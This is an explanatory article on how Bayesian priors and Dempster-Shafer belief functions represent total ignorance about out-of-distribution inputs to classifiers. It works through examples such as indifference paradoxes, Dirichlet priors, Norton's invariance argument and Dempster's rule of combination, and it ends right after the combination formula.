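# Representing total ignorance about out-of-distribution inputs: belief functions and Bayesian priors in machine learning

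## What does it mean for a model to be ignorant about an input?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it with an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples. The trained classifier gives an answer for any input of the right format, even one unlike everything in the training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to flag these unfamiliar inputs. This raises an older question from statistics and philosophy about how to express ignorance in numbers. Bayesian statistics starts from a probability distribution chosen before any data arrive. Dempster-Shafer theory generalises probability by allowing belief to be assigned to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones.

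### Five cases

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on ordinary photographs of cats, dogs and horses. Those three words are the only answers it can give. Five situations pull apart the things people mean by "the model doesn't know":

- A blurred photo. The animal is a cat or a dog, certainly not a horse, and the blur hides which. The training set contained plenty of photos like it.
- A thermal image of a cat. No training image looked like this, but "cat" is on the list and is correct.
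- A photo of a truck. Every available answer is wrong.
- A fair draw. Someone picks cat, dog or horse by a fair three-way lottery and puts that animal in a closed box.
- An unknown animal. A closed box holds a cat, a dog or a horse, and nobody has any information about how it got there.

For the blurred photo, a good classifier outputs something like 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Both boxes lead to 1/3 for each answer. These numbers are the known odds in the fair draw, but for the unknown animal they mean only that there is no reason to favour one answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this difference by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may find both meanings equally likely, just as with the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

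The difference between a box filled by a fair lottery and a box of unknown origin matters when a system can refuse to answer, wait, or collect information, because it then helps to know whether there is anything to find out. It arguably doesn't matter if someone must name the animal right now, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often defend a purely probabilistic approach this way. The two cases also lead to different predictions over a series of boxes. If ten boxes filled by the fair lottery all hold cats, the chance of a cat in the eleventh is still 1/3, whereas after ten cats in boxes of unknown origin, most people would expect another cat.

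### Why a standard classifier always gives an answer

A typical neural network first computes one score per class, a number that can be positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities sum to 1 for any input, which leaves none for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities.

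That would do little harm if training taught the network to give flat outputs on strange inputs, but nothing in ordinary training does. As D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, the usual training objective is an average error over the training distribution. An input that never occurs under that distribution has no weight in the average. Two networks could agree on every animal photo, disagree wildly about trucks, and have the same training loss.

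*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a sharper version of this for a simple case. It assumes that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud in input space and that the classifier is linear. After training has converged, the classifier responds only to directions along which the class centres differ. With three classes, there are at most two such directions. An image of a truck that matches an image of a horse along those two gets the same output, however much the images differ in their thousands of other dimensions. Real networks are not linear, but the paper derives a similar result for the non-linear case under further assumptions.

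A network can also become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero (the theorem also covers a "leaky" variant). Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. If we multiply an input by larger and larger factors, it eventually stays inside one outermost region, where each score changes at its own constant rate. The gap between the leading score and the rest then grows without limit, and softmax pushes the leading class's probability towards 1. This happens for almost every starting input, as long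 as no two classes have identical slopes in a region.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. They also prove that another kind of network, built from functions that fade with distance from the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from those examples. The overconfidence therefore depends on how the network computes its scores, not on softmax alone.

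### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is OOD if it is very unlikely, or impossible, under the distribution that produced the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. D'Angelo and Henning use essentially this definition, but they don't claim it is meaningful, and they say that no universal mathematical definition exists. By this definition, the blurred photo is in-distribution, and the thermal cat and the truck are OOD.

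"Very unlikely" is hard to make precise. One obvious rule is to call an input OOD if the training distribution has low density there (density being probability per unit of volume). Suppose the training data are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and new numbers arrive from a bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.01. The new numbers all lie close to 0, where the training density is highest, so the rule labels none of them OOD, even though as a group they are clearly distributed differently from the training data. Any one of them, however, could easily have come from the training distribution. A test for whether data are typical would detect the difference, but D'Angelo and Henning observe that such a test has to look at sets of inputs, while a classifier usually has to judge one at a time.

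Another defect of density is that it depends on the coordinates, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out. Storing pixel brightness on a logarithmic scale can change which of two images has the higher density without changing what either image shows. A rule that accepts only inputs the training distribution could have produced is too strict. Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all pixel patterns, and a little camera noise is likely to push a good cat photo outside it.

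Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, so they proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used set of tests for OOD detectors. A new distribution is OOD if, for any percentage below 100, some region contains more than that percentage of the new data but has arbitrarily little probability under the training distribution. Roughly, almost all the new data falls where training data almost never does. This definition is precise, but it classifies whole distributions and has no category for inputs that are merely unlikely.

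It is also hard to reconcile with the thermal cat example. The literature separates covariate shift, where the input looks different but its label stays valid, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes semantic shift as the main target of OOD detection. Accordingly, Zhang and colleagues count changed images of known classes as in-distribution, arguing that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. But their definition, read literally, makes a collection of thermal cats OOD for a model trained only on ordinary photos.

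Part of the disagreement over what counts as OOD is about purpose. Long and colleagues find no consensus on whether a sketch of a dog, or a dog of an unseen breed, is OOD for a model that has a "dog" class, and benchmarks differ on where they set the boundary. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal distinguish four things researchers mean by the term and warn that progress on one can be mistaken for progress on all of them.

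The terms near-OOD and far-OOD have a similar problem. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it. For the animal classifier, a donkey is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), used "near" for new classes in a familiar style and "far" for new classes in an obviously different one. By that convention a photo of a truck is near-OOD, even though trucks don't look much like animals. Zhang and colleagues sort some datasets by content and others by how well existing detectors perform on them. The second method almost guarantees by definition that far-OOD inputs are easier to detect.

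### Scoring a detector

An OOD detector gives each input a score, which is higher for inputs that seem more foreign, and flags those at or above a threshold. The usual measure of its quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) gives a more intuitive interpretation of AUROC. When OOD inputs are the class to detect, it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

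Suppose a detector scores two in-distribution inputs, a sharp photo of a horse and the blurred photo, at 0.1 and 0.5, and two OOD inputs, the thermal cat and the truck, at 0.4 and 0.9. The truck outscores both in-distribution photos, but the thermal cat outscores only the horse. Three of the four pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering the truck's score to 0.51 would not change it. A developer therefore cannot tell from a high AUROC where to put the threshold or what a score of 0.9 means.

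*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that people scored 0.959 on a near-OOD task. They had to pick out images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, that were mixed with images from the related collection CIFAR-100.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector that measured how far each image's internal features lay from those of the training classes scored 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped.

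In the small example, the blurred photo wrongly ranks above the thermal cat. This reflects what Li and colleagues consider a fundamental confusion between uncertainty about which label to assign and uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. Photographs that contain several objects get high label uncertainty even though they come from the training distribution. In Li and colleagues' tests, detectors based on label uncertainty separated such photographs from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

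### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, so more data would not remove it, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could fill. Uncertainty about the fair draw is aleatoric, because watching a thousand more draws will not improve anyone's guess about the next. Uncertainty about the unknown animal is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use an example from earlier work in which a weather forecaster is very sure that the chance of rain on one day is 50%, but has only a shaky estimate of 20% for another day, based on little data.

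Uncertainty about the blurred photo counts as aleatoric because more training photos won't restore the missing detail, though a sharper camera would have captured it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that "reducible" is imprecise, since uncertainty that is irreducible given one description of the input may vanish when someone adds a new measurement. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore holds only relative to a fixed setting.

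Uncertainty about the thermal image of a cat is clearly epistemic, since training on labelled thermal images would remove it. The term fits the truck less well, because more photos of cats, dogs and horses might not remove the network's uncertainty about it, and none of the available labels is correct. D'Angelo and Henning doubt that uncertainty about inputs outside the range of the problem should be called "epistemic", but they use the word for lack of a better one.

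### Two proposals

Both proposals need a way to represent what a model has and has not learned. In Bayesian statistics, the prior is the probability distribution someone holds over hypotheses before seeing the data, and the posterior is the distribution after. Each hypothesis's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that hypothesis. Suppose a box was filled either by the fair lottery or by someone who always picks cats, with a prior of 1/2 on each. The box turns out to hold a cat. A cat has probability 1/3 under the lottery and 1 under the cat-lover, so the posterior is 1/4 for the lottery and 3/4 for the cat-lover. The probability that the next box from the same source holds a cat is then 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1, or 5/6.

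The Bayesian proposal keeps probability and adds a distribution over the class probabilities themselves, such as a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. For the fair draw, this distribution is concentrated at the single point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For the unknown animal, it can spread over every way of dividing probability among the three classes. Both distributions average to 1/3 per class, but they differ in their spread. In a Bayesian neural network, the prior covers the network's weights, and a prediction averages over all the weights that remain plausible after training. Networks with these different weights agree where the training data settle the answer. Far from the data, on this proposal, the prediction falls back on the prior and the networks disagree, and their disagreement is the sign of ignorance.

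The other proposal comes from Dempster-Shafer theory and Philippe Smets's later version of it, the transferable belief model. Here a total belief of 1 is divided among sets of answers as well as single answers. For the fair draw, cat, dog and horse each get 1/3. For the unknown animal, all of the belief goes to the set {cat, dog, horse}. This assignment, called the vacuous belief function, represents certainty that the answer is in the set without favoring any animal. The transferable belief model splits that belief equally, giving 1/3 to each animal, only when someone has to bet. A classifier built this way outputs its belief in each class, along with the share of belief committed to no particular answer. That share should approach 1 as inputs become unfamiliar.

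## Can a Bayesian prior express total ignorance?

A Bayesian who knows nothing about the unknown animal still has to start from some distribution, and 1/3 each for cat, dog and horse seems the obvious choice. This choice follows the principle of indifference, under which we should assign equal belief to several outcomes if we have no grounds for preferring any one of them (Norton, 2008, *Ignorance and Indifference*). Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability itself along these lines in 1814, as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. John Maynard Keynes later named the principle, although, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, he did not support it.

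The principle often works. If a prize lies behind one of three doors, almost everyone agrees that each door has a 1/3 chance. Supporters of the principle reasonably argue that a person who assigned unequal probabilities would be claiming knowledge they don't have. Problems arise when the same person can describe the same possibilities in two ways.

### Two ways to count the animals

The principle of indifference gives each possible answer the same probability when nothing favours any of them. If we ask whether an unknown animal is a cat, there are two answers, so "cat" gets 1/2. If we ask which of three animals it is, "cat" gets 1/3, although we have learned nothing new. Keynes gave the example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. France gets 1/3, but if we merge the other two into "the British Isles", France gets 1/2.

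A classifier's developer chooses how to divide the possibilities into classes. If the developer replaces "dog" with "terrier", "spaniel" and "hound", a uniform prior over the new list gives cats 1/5 and dogs 3/5, even though the box has not changed.

One response is to treat only one list as correct. Norton reports that the statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman proposed choosing the level of detail by scientific judgement. He finds it far-fetched that some property of one list would entitle us to be indifferent over that list alone. He also asks what happens if such a property exists but we are too ignorant to know about it. A developer usually has a reason to prefer the list of cat, dog and horse, since those are the answers users want, but that reason is not evidence of how often each animal appears.

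### Cubes, and a glass of wine and water

The problem gets worse with continuous quantities. Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and we want the probability that the next cube's side is at most half a foot. Spreading probability evenly over side length gives 1/2. But these are exactly the cubes with a face area of at most 1/4 of a square foot, or equivalently a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot. Spreading probability evenly over face area therefore gives 1/4, and over volume, 1/8.

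The answers differ because cubing a number stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Sides from 0 to 0.5 cover only the volumes from 0 to 0.125, while sides from 0.5 to 1 cover the rest. A uniform prior meant to express ignorance about the side therefore strongly favors small volumes, with half of its probability on the smallest eighth of the range. The corresponding density for the volume V is 1/(3V^(2/3)), which grows without limit as V approaches 0.

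The philosopher Roger White has defended the principle against this kind of example. The contradiction arises only if someone judges that the evidence does not favour any of several equal ranges of length over another, and judges the same about equal ranges of area or volume. White argues that these judgements conflict before anyone assigns a probability, so at least one must be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out that we would still need a systematic account of which judgement to give up.

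Norton answers such defences with an example in which neither description has any advantage. A glass holds a mixture of wine and water, and all we know is that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2. A uniform prior on the first ratio gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more water than wine. A uniform prior on the second gives 1/3. Anything we could say in favour of one ratio applies equally to the other, because swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns either description into the other.

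A prior that respects this symmetry must give probability 1/2 to "more water than wine". One such prior has a density proportional to 1/x, where x is either ratio. But the uniform prior doesn't respect the symmetry, so the principle of indifference fails for both descriptions.

### Norton's argument from invariance

The wine example suggests a better method than spreading probability evenly: find the relabellings that leave the problem unchanged, and look for a prior that they also leave unchanged. The physicist E. T. Jaynes developed this method partly in response to the paradoxes above. Norton argues that it also leads to a contradiction.

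He starts from what he calls the principle of the invariance of ignorance, which holds that ignorance stays the same when we switch between two perfectly symmetric descriptions. He calls two descriptions perfectly symmetric if they cover exactly the same possibilities and differ only in their labels, and if applying the relabelling twice restores the original labels. Swapping "water" and "wine" is one such relabelling.

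Suppose all we know about some quantity x is that it lies between 0 and 1. We could equally describe it by 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 1, and applying the same relabelling again gives back x. The same is true of 1 − √(2x − x²), which turns 0.2 into 0.4 and 0.4 into 0.2. By Norton's principle, the prior must stay the same under both relabellings.

Under the first relabelling, the probability that x is greater than 0.2 becomes the probability that the new quantity is less than 0.8. Since the prior must be the same for the old and new quantities, this equals the probability that x is less than 0.8. By the same reasoning, the second relabelling makes the probability that x is greater than 0.2 equal to the probability that x is less than 0.4. So x is as likely to be below 0.4 as below 0.8, which leaves no probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from 0.4 instead of 0.2 leaves no probability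 between 0.2 and 0.6. By varying the starting point, we can show that there is no probability anywhere between 0 and 1. But the total probability has to be 1, so no prior can stay the same under both relabellings.

Norton similarly argues that someone completely ignorant about a statement should be just as ignorant about its negation. Swapping the two is a relabelling, and doing it twice restores the original labels. For the unknown animal, this gives "cat" and "not cat" a probability of 1/2 each, and likewise for dog and horse. The probabilities of the three animals then add up to 3/2.

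Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He proposes instead assigning the same degree of belief to every statement that is neither certain nor impossible, so "cat" and "cat or dog" receive the same degree. He acknowledges that Bayesian updating does not change this state, which makes it an awkward starting point for any system that has to learn.

The strength of this argument depends on how much we know about x. If x is the proportion of cats in some collection, then 1 − x is the proportion of other animals, but 1 − √(2x − x²) doesn't correspond to anything we would count. A Bayesian can therefore deny that the two relabellings deserve equal treatment. But this reply requires knowing what x represents, so it only defends priors for partial ignorance. Jaynes ended up in a similar position. In 1973, he suggested that the wine-and-water problem might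 be overdetermined, with more symmetries than any solution could satisfy. In his last book, he wrote that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to define a mathematical problem. Norton calls this circular, since the only evidence of vagueness is that Jaynes's method gives no answer. It is still sensible advice for someone choosing a prior, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a prior can express total ignorance.

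### One third for two different reasons

If we fix the classes as cat, dog and horse, giving each a probability of 1/3 is consistent, but we would give the same probabilities for a draw known to be fair. Keynes made this point with two urns of ten balls, one holding five white and five black balls and the other holding white and black balls in an unknown ratio. The principle of indifference gives a probability of 1/2 for drawing a white ball from either urn, although we know far less about the second.

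Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) raise the same objection for machine learning in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*. Gong and Meng (2020) explain in *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* that ordinary probabilities have this limitation because any assignment of them amounts to specific knowledge about how frequent one state is relative to another. For example, assigning 1/3 to each animal implies that cats should turn up as often as dogs.

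Bayesians can reply with a second-order prior, the distribution over class probabilities introduced earlier. Suppose the boxes come from some source that produces cats, dogs and horses with fixed but unknown probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution with parameters a, b and c, written Dir(a, b, c), gives any particular combination of these probabilities a density proportional to

p(cat)^(a−1) × p(dog)^(b−1) × p(horse)^(c−1).

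In Dir(1,1,1), all the exponents are 0, so the density is the same for every combination of probabilities. In Dir(100,100,100), almost all of the distribution lies close to the even split. The probability that the next animal is of a given kind is that kind's parameter divided by the sum of the parameters, so both priors give a cat probability 1/3. But the cat probability is much more uncertain under Dir(1,1,1), where its standard deviation is 0.24, than under Dir(100,100,100), where it is 0.03.

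To update the prior, we add 1 to an animal's parameter each time that animal appears. After three cats in a row, Dir(1,1,1) becomes Dir(4,1,1), and the probability that the next animal is a cat is 4/6, or 0.67. Dir(100,100,100) becomes Dir(103,100,100), which gives 103/303, or 0.34. This is what we'd want, since three cats should change our beliefs a lot if we know nothing about the source, but very little if we already believe it is a fair lottery. Someone who starts from Dir(1,1,1) and sees 99 cats, 99 dogs and 99 horses ends up with exactly Dir(100,100,100).

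So a Bayesian can separate ignorance from known chance. The objection still applies to a classifier that reports only the averaged probabilities, because the two priors have the same average.

### Is the second-order prior empty?

The flatness of Dir(1,1,1) depends on the description here too, so it doesn't show that the prior contains no information. If we merge dogs and horses into "not cat", Dir(1,1,1) becomes Dir(1,2), which is not flat and gives a probability of only 1/4 that the source produces cats more than half the time. Someone who started with "cat" and "not cat" and chose the flat prior Dir(1,1) would give 1/2. After three cats in a row, the probability that the next animal is a cat is also different: 2/3 under Dir(1,1,1) and 4/5 under Dir(1,1). The second number follows from Laplace's rule of succession, under which something that has happened N times in a row will happen again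 with probability (N+1)/(N+2).

We can also be indifferent about whole sequences of animals. If we give each of the 81 possible sequences of four animals a probability of 1/81, then after three cats the fourth animal is a cat with probability 1/3. We have learned nothing from the first three, just as if we knew that the lottery was fair.

Alternatively, we can be indifferent about the totals. Four animals can be split among cats, dogs and horses in 15 ways. We give each split a probability of 1/15 and share it equally among the orders that produce it. Four cats have only one order, which gets the full 1/15. Three cats and a dog have four orders, so three cats followed by a dog gets 1/60, and so does three cats followed by a horse. After three cats, the probability of a fourth is therefore (4/60)/(6/60), or 2/3, the same as with Dir(1,1,1).

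The philosopher Rudolf Carnap preferred to treat totals equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this gives more weight to uniform sequences and so makes learning from experience possible. That is a good reason to want such a prior, but it means that Dir(1,1,1) encodes a substantial belief about the world, namely that the future will resemble the past.

In machine learning, the prior is usually over models rather than directly over class probabilities. Hofman and colleagues point out that a uniform prior over models does not normally give a uniform distribution over predictions, and that its predictions differ from one input to another. A prior meant to express ignorance then appears to contain information about each input.

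A toy model shows how strange this can get. Suppose a classifier that tells cats from dogs has a single weight w, which we know only to lie between −1 and 1. It multiplies each input, a number x, by w and passes the scores wx and 0 through softmax to get the probabilities of cat and dog. We put a uniform prior on w and look at the predictions before any training:

- At x = 0, every value of w gives a cat probability of exactly 1/2.
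- At x = 1, the cat probability lies somewhere between 0.27 and 0.73, depending on w.
- At x = 10, 78% of the possible weights give more than 0.9 to one of the two animals.

The average prediction is 1/2 in all three cases. But at x = 0, the prior expresses certainty that cat and dog are equally likely. At x = 10, it expresses confidence that one of the two labels is nearly certain, but favors neither. Someone who chose a uniform prior for w because they knew nothing about it would not have meant either of these things. Priors over the millions of weights in a real network can have similar unintended effects.

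### Letting a rule choose the prior

If flat priors depend on the description, perhaps a rule can pick a prior that doesn't. Harold Jeffreys proposed the best-known rule of this kind. For example, we might want a prior for an unknown length of time t that leads people to the same conclusions whether they measure in minutes or seconds. Only a density proportional to 1/t does this. It gives the range from 1 to 10 seconds the same weight as the range from 10 to 100 seconds, and converting to minutes doesn't change this.

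A prior of this form also gives the same probabilities whether we work with length or area. Suppose a square has a side between 1 and 4 centimetres. The probability that its side is at most 2 centimetres is 1/3 if we spread probability evenly over lengths and 1/5 if we spread it evenly over areas. It is 1/2 with either a density proportional to 1/length or a density proportional to 1/area.

Jeffreys's general rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the unknown quantity. If we switch from one variable to another, the Fisher information changes so that the two priors agree. This solves the cube problem if we have a model of how the data arise. For the probabilities of cat, dog and horse, the rule gives Dir(½,½,½).

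Reference priors are chosen so that we expect to learn the most from a large amount of data. In standard problems with one unknown quantity, they agree with Jeffreys's rule. With several unknowns, the reference prior can depend on which one we care about most.

All of the priors below predict a cat with probability 1/3 at the start:

| Prior | Standard deviation of the cat probability | Probability of a cat after three cats |
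|---|---|---|
| Dir(0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Dir(½, ½, ½), from Jeffreys's rule | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Dir(1, 1, 1), flat | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Dir(100, 100, 100) | 0.03 | 0.34 |

A prior with a very wide spread can express an extreme opinion rather than ignorance. Dir(0.01, 0.01, 0.01) is spread so widely because it puts nearly all of its probability on sources that almost always produce the same animal. After a single cat, the predicted probability of another is 0.98.

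Jeffreys's rule avoids this extreme but not the first objection. Applied to "cat" and "not cat", it gives Dir(½,½), and the probability of another cat after three cats is 0.88 instead of 0.78. The rule is consistent when we change variables, but not when we split or merge classes. The prior also depends on the planned experiment. Someone who plans to toss a coin ten times and someone who plans to toss it until the third head get different Jeffreys priors, even though they are equally ignorant about the coin. For this reason, Liu and Martin (2018), in *Frameworks for prior-free posterior probabilistic inference*, doubt that methods using such priors are really Bayesian. They also argue that every prior is informative, since it fully specifies the relative importance of any two possible values. Still, they accept that these priors help build methods with good error rates over repeated use.

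Norton welcomes names like "reference prior" and "priors constructed by some formal rule" because they don't imply that the prior describes ignorance. He also objects to Jaynes's derivation of the 1/t prior. Jaynes imagines two completely ignorant people who use different units and says that they are in the same state of knowledge. But if one uses minutes and the other seconds, both can know that the number in seconds will be 60 times the number in minutes, so their situations aren't perfectly symmetric. It may be reasonable to ignore this difference, but doing so is a judgement of plausibility that the symmetry alone doesn't require.

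### Treating the prior as an assumption

Many Bayesians would say that these objections don't apply to them, because they never claimed that a prior could contain no information. Subjective Bayesians such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage accept any coherent prior, which means at least that it obeys the rules of probability. Some compare a prior to the premises of an argument. We can use logic to check whether our premises are consistent and to work out what follows from them, but we have to get the premises from somewhere else. On this view, Dir(1,1,1) is a modelling assumption like any other, and people who dislike its consequences should choose a different prior.

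The usual worry is that this lets people believe whatever they like. Subjective Bayesians often reply that shared evidence brings opinions together. Suppose one person starts from Dir(1,1,1) and another from Dir(20,1,1), so they give the next animal a 0.33 and a 0.91 probability of being a cat. After both have seen 1,000 animals, including 300 cats, their probabilities are 0.300 and 0.313. Mathematicians have proved general versions of this result under certain conditions, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, opinions may merge too slowly to help anyone.

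This reply is much weaker for OOD inputs. People with different priors come to agree because they share evidence, and a classifier trained on ordinary photos has little or no evidence about thermal images. Two developers' models may agree about every ordinary photo of a cat but disagree about a thermal image of one because the developers chose different priors, and more ordinary photos may not resolve the disagreement. If a model's answer for OOD inputs depends on an assumption, someone should choose that assumption deliberately rather than use a uniform distribution over the weights because it sounds neutral.

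A single distribution over cat, dog and horse doesn't distinguish knowing the odds from knowing nothing. A second-order distribution does, despite the objections, but it has to assume something about the source, and no distribution at either level stays neutral under every way of describing the problem. The objections therefore refute the claim that a prior can express *total* ignorance, but they don't undermine Bayesian updating or openly chosen priors. Nor do they require abandoning probability. In *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, Benétreau-Dupin (2014) answers Norton by replacing the single prior with a set of priors.

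## How does a belief function express total ignorance?

A single probability distribution has to assign a specific probability to "cat", even for the unknown animal. With a belief function, we can assign belief to a set such as {cat, dog} without dividing it between the two, so the probability of "cat" can remain unspecified.

Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics of belief functions in the 1960s for problems in statistical inference. His student Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), and Cuzzolin traces the term "belief function" to Shafer's proposal in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory* (2018). Smets's transferable belief model uses belief functions to represent a person's beliefs without assuming an underlying probability distribution. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (2000), Smets disliked the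 label "Dempster-Shafer theory" because it covers several models with different meanings, and he blamed it for most of the confusion in the literature.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a frame Θ, the set of answers under consideration. For the animal classifier, Θ = {cat, dog, horse}. This set has eight subsets, including Θ itself and the empty set ∅. A mass function m gives each subset a number from 0 to 1, and the eight numbers add up to 1. The mass m(A) is the share of belief that supports A but nothing more specific than A. Shafer requires m(∅) = 0, which we assume for now.

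*Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2021) explains where such numbers might come from with a story about a murder witness, adapted here to the unknown animal. Suppose a short-sighted witness, who is drunk 20% of the time, looked into the box and reports a small animal, meaning a cat or a dog. If the witness was sober, the animal is a cat or a dog, so m({cat, dog}) = 0.8. If the witness was drunk, we learn nothing from the report, so m(Θ) = 0.2. The 0.2 doesn't go to "horse", because a drunk witness's report is no evidence for a horse either.

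We can then calculate two numbers for any proposition A:

- Belief, Bel(A), is the sum of m(B) over all non-empty sets B that lie entirely inside A. It counts the mass that implies A.
- Plausibility, Pl(A), is the sum of m(B) over all sets B that share at least one member with A. It counts the mass that doesn't contradict A.

Given the witness's report, "cat or dog" has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. "Horse" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2, since Θ is the only set with mass that contains "horse". "Cat" has a plausibility of 1 but a belief of 0, because neither {cat, dog} nor Θ lies inside {cat}. The plausibility of A equals 1 minus the belief in "not A", as long as m(∅) = 0.

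The table gives belief and plausibility for the two boxes, and for the unknown animal once the witness has spoken:

| Proposition | Fair draw | Unknown animal | Unknown animal, with witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Horse | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.2 |
| Cat or dog | 2/3 and 2/3 | 0 and 1 | 0.8 and 1 |
| Cat, dog or horse | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

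For the fair draw, all the mass is on single animals. Belief and plausibility are then equal and follow the ordinary rules of probability, so every probability distribution is also a belief function.

### The vacuous belief function

With no witness, the belief function is vacuous, with m(Θ) = 1. Every proposition that is neither certain nor impossible has belief 0 and plausibility 1. A belief of 0 in "cat" therefore means only that no evidence supports "cat". It doesn't mean that a cat is unlikely, since "not a cat" also has belief 0.

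Smets argues that total ignorance requires zero belief in each possibility, using an example in which three sheets of paper, labelled A, B and C, each have a statement on them. You know that exactly one statement is true, but you don't know what any of them says. By symmetry, you should believe each to the same degree, α. Smets also argues that you have no reason to believe "A or B" more or less than C, so it should get α too. For belief functions, the belief in "A or B" must be at least the belief in A plus the belief in B, since A and B can't both be true. So α must be at least 2α, which is possible only if α is 0. Norton made a similar demand in the invariance argument, and no probability distribution could meet it.

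The vacuous function also stays vacuous when the list of answers changes. Suppose the developer again replaces "dog" with "terrier", "spaniel" and "hound". To express the old beliefs on the finer list, we move the mass on each old set to the new set with the same meaning. All the mass was on {cat, dog, horse}, so it moves to {cat, terrier, spaniel, hound, horse}, the whole new frame. "Cat" still has belief 0 and plausibility 1, whereas under a uniform prior its probability would fall from 1/3 to 1/5.

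The same holds for the mixture of wine and water. As Denœux points out, if all we know about a quantity is that it lies in some set, all we know about any function of that quantity is that it lies in the corresponding set. "More water than wine" gets belief 0 and plausibility 1 whichever ratio we use.

If the list of answers is complete, a belief function can express total ignorance however finely the answers are divided, which a single prior cannot do. Splitting "dog" into breeds doesn't change the opinion because the new list covers the same animals, but adding "truck" would, because the original list ruled trucks out.

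Most states of knowledge lie between ignorance and certainty. For these, Smets uses the *principle of minimal commitment*, which says that no set should receive more support than the evidence justifies. Suppose you adopt the opinion of a colleague who tells you only that her belief in "cat" is 0.3 and her belief in "dog or horse" is 0.5. You then put 0.3 on {cat}, 0.5 on {dog, horse} and the remaining 0.2, your ignorance mass, on Θ.

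### Dempster's rule

A second clue about the box now arrives. Someone blew a dog whistle and the animal didn't react, which suggests a cat or a horse. But there is only a 60% chance that the whistle works, so the clue gives m({cat, horse}) = 0.6 and m(Θ) = 0.4. Dempster's rule combines the two mass functions in three steps:

1. Take every pair of sets, one from each mass function, and multiply their masses.
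2. Give the product to the intersection of the two sets, meaning the answers they have in common.
3. If some pairs have no answer in common, discard their products and divide the rest by what remains, so that the masses again add up to 1.

Here the products are:

| | Whistle works: {cat, horse}, 0.6 | Whistle broken: Θ, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Witness sober: {cat, dog}, 0.8 | {cat}, 0.48 | {cat, dog}, 0.32 |
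| Witness drunk: Θ, 0.2 | {cat, horse}, 0.12 | Θ, 0.08 |

Every pair has an answer in common, so no mass is discarded. The belief in "cat" is now 0.48, although neither clue alone supported "cat" specifically. The ignorance mass has fallen to 0.08.

As a formula, the combined mass of a non-empty set A is

m(A) = 1/(1 − κ) × Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), summed over all pairs with B ∩ C = A.

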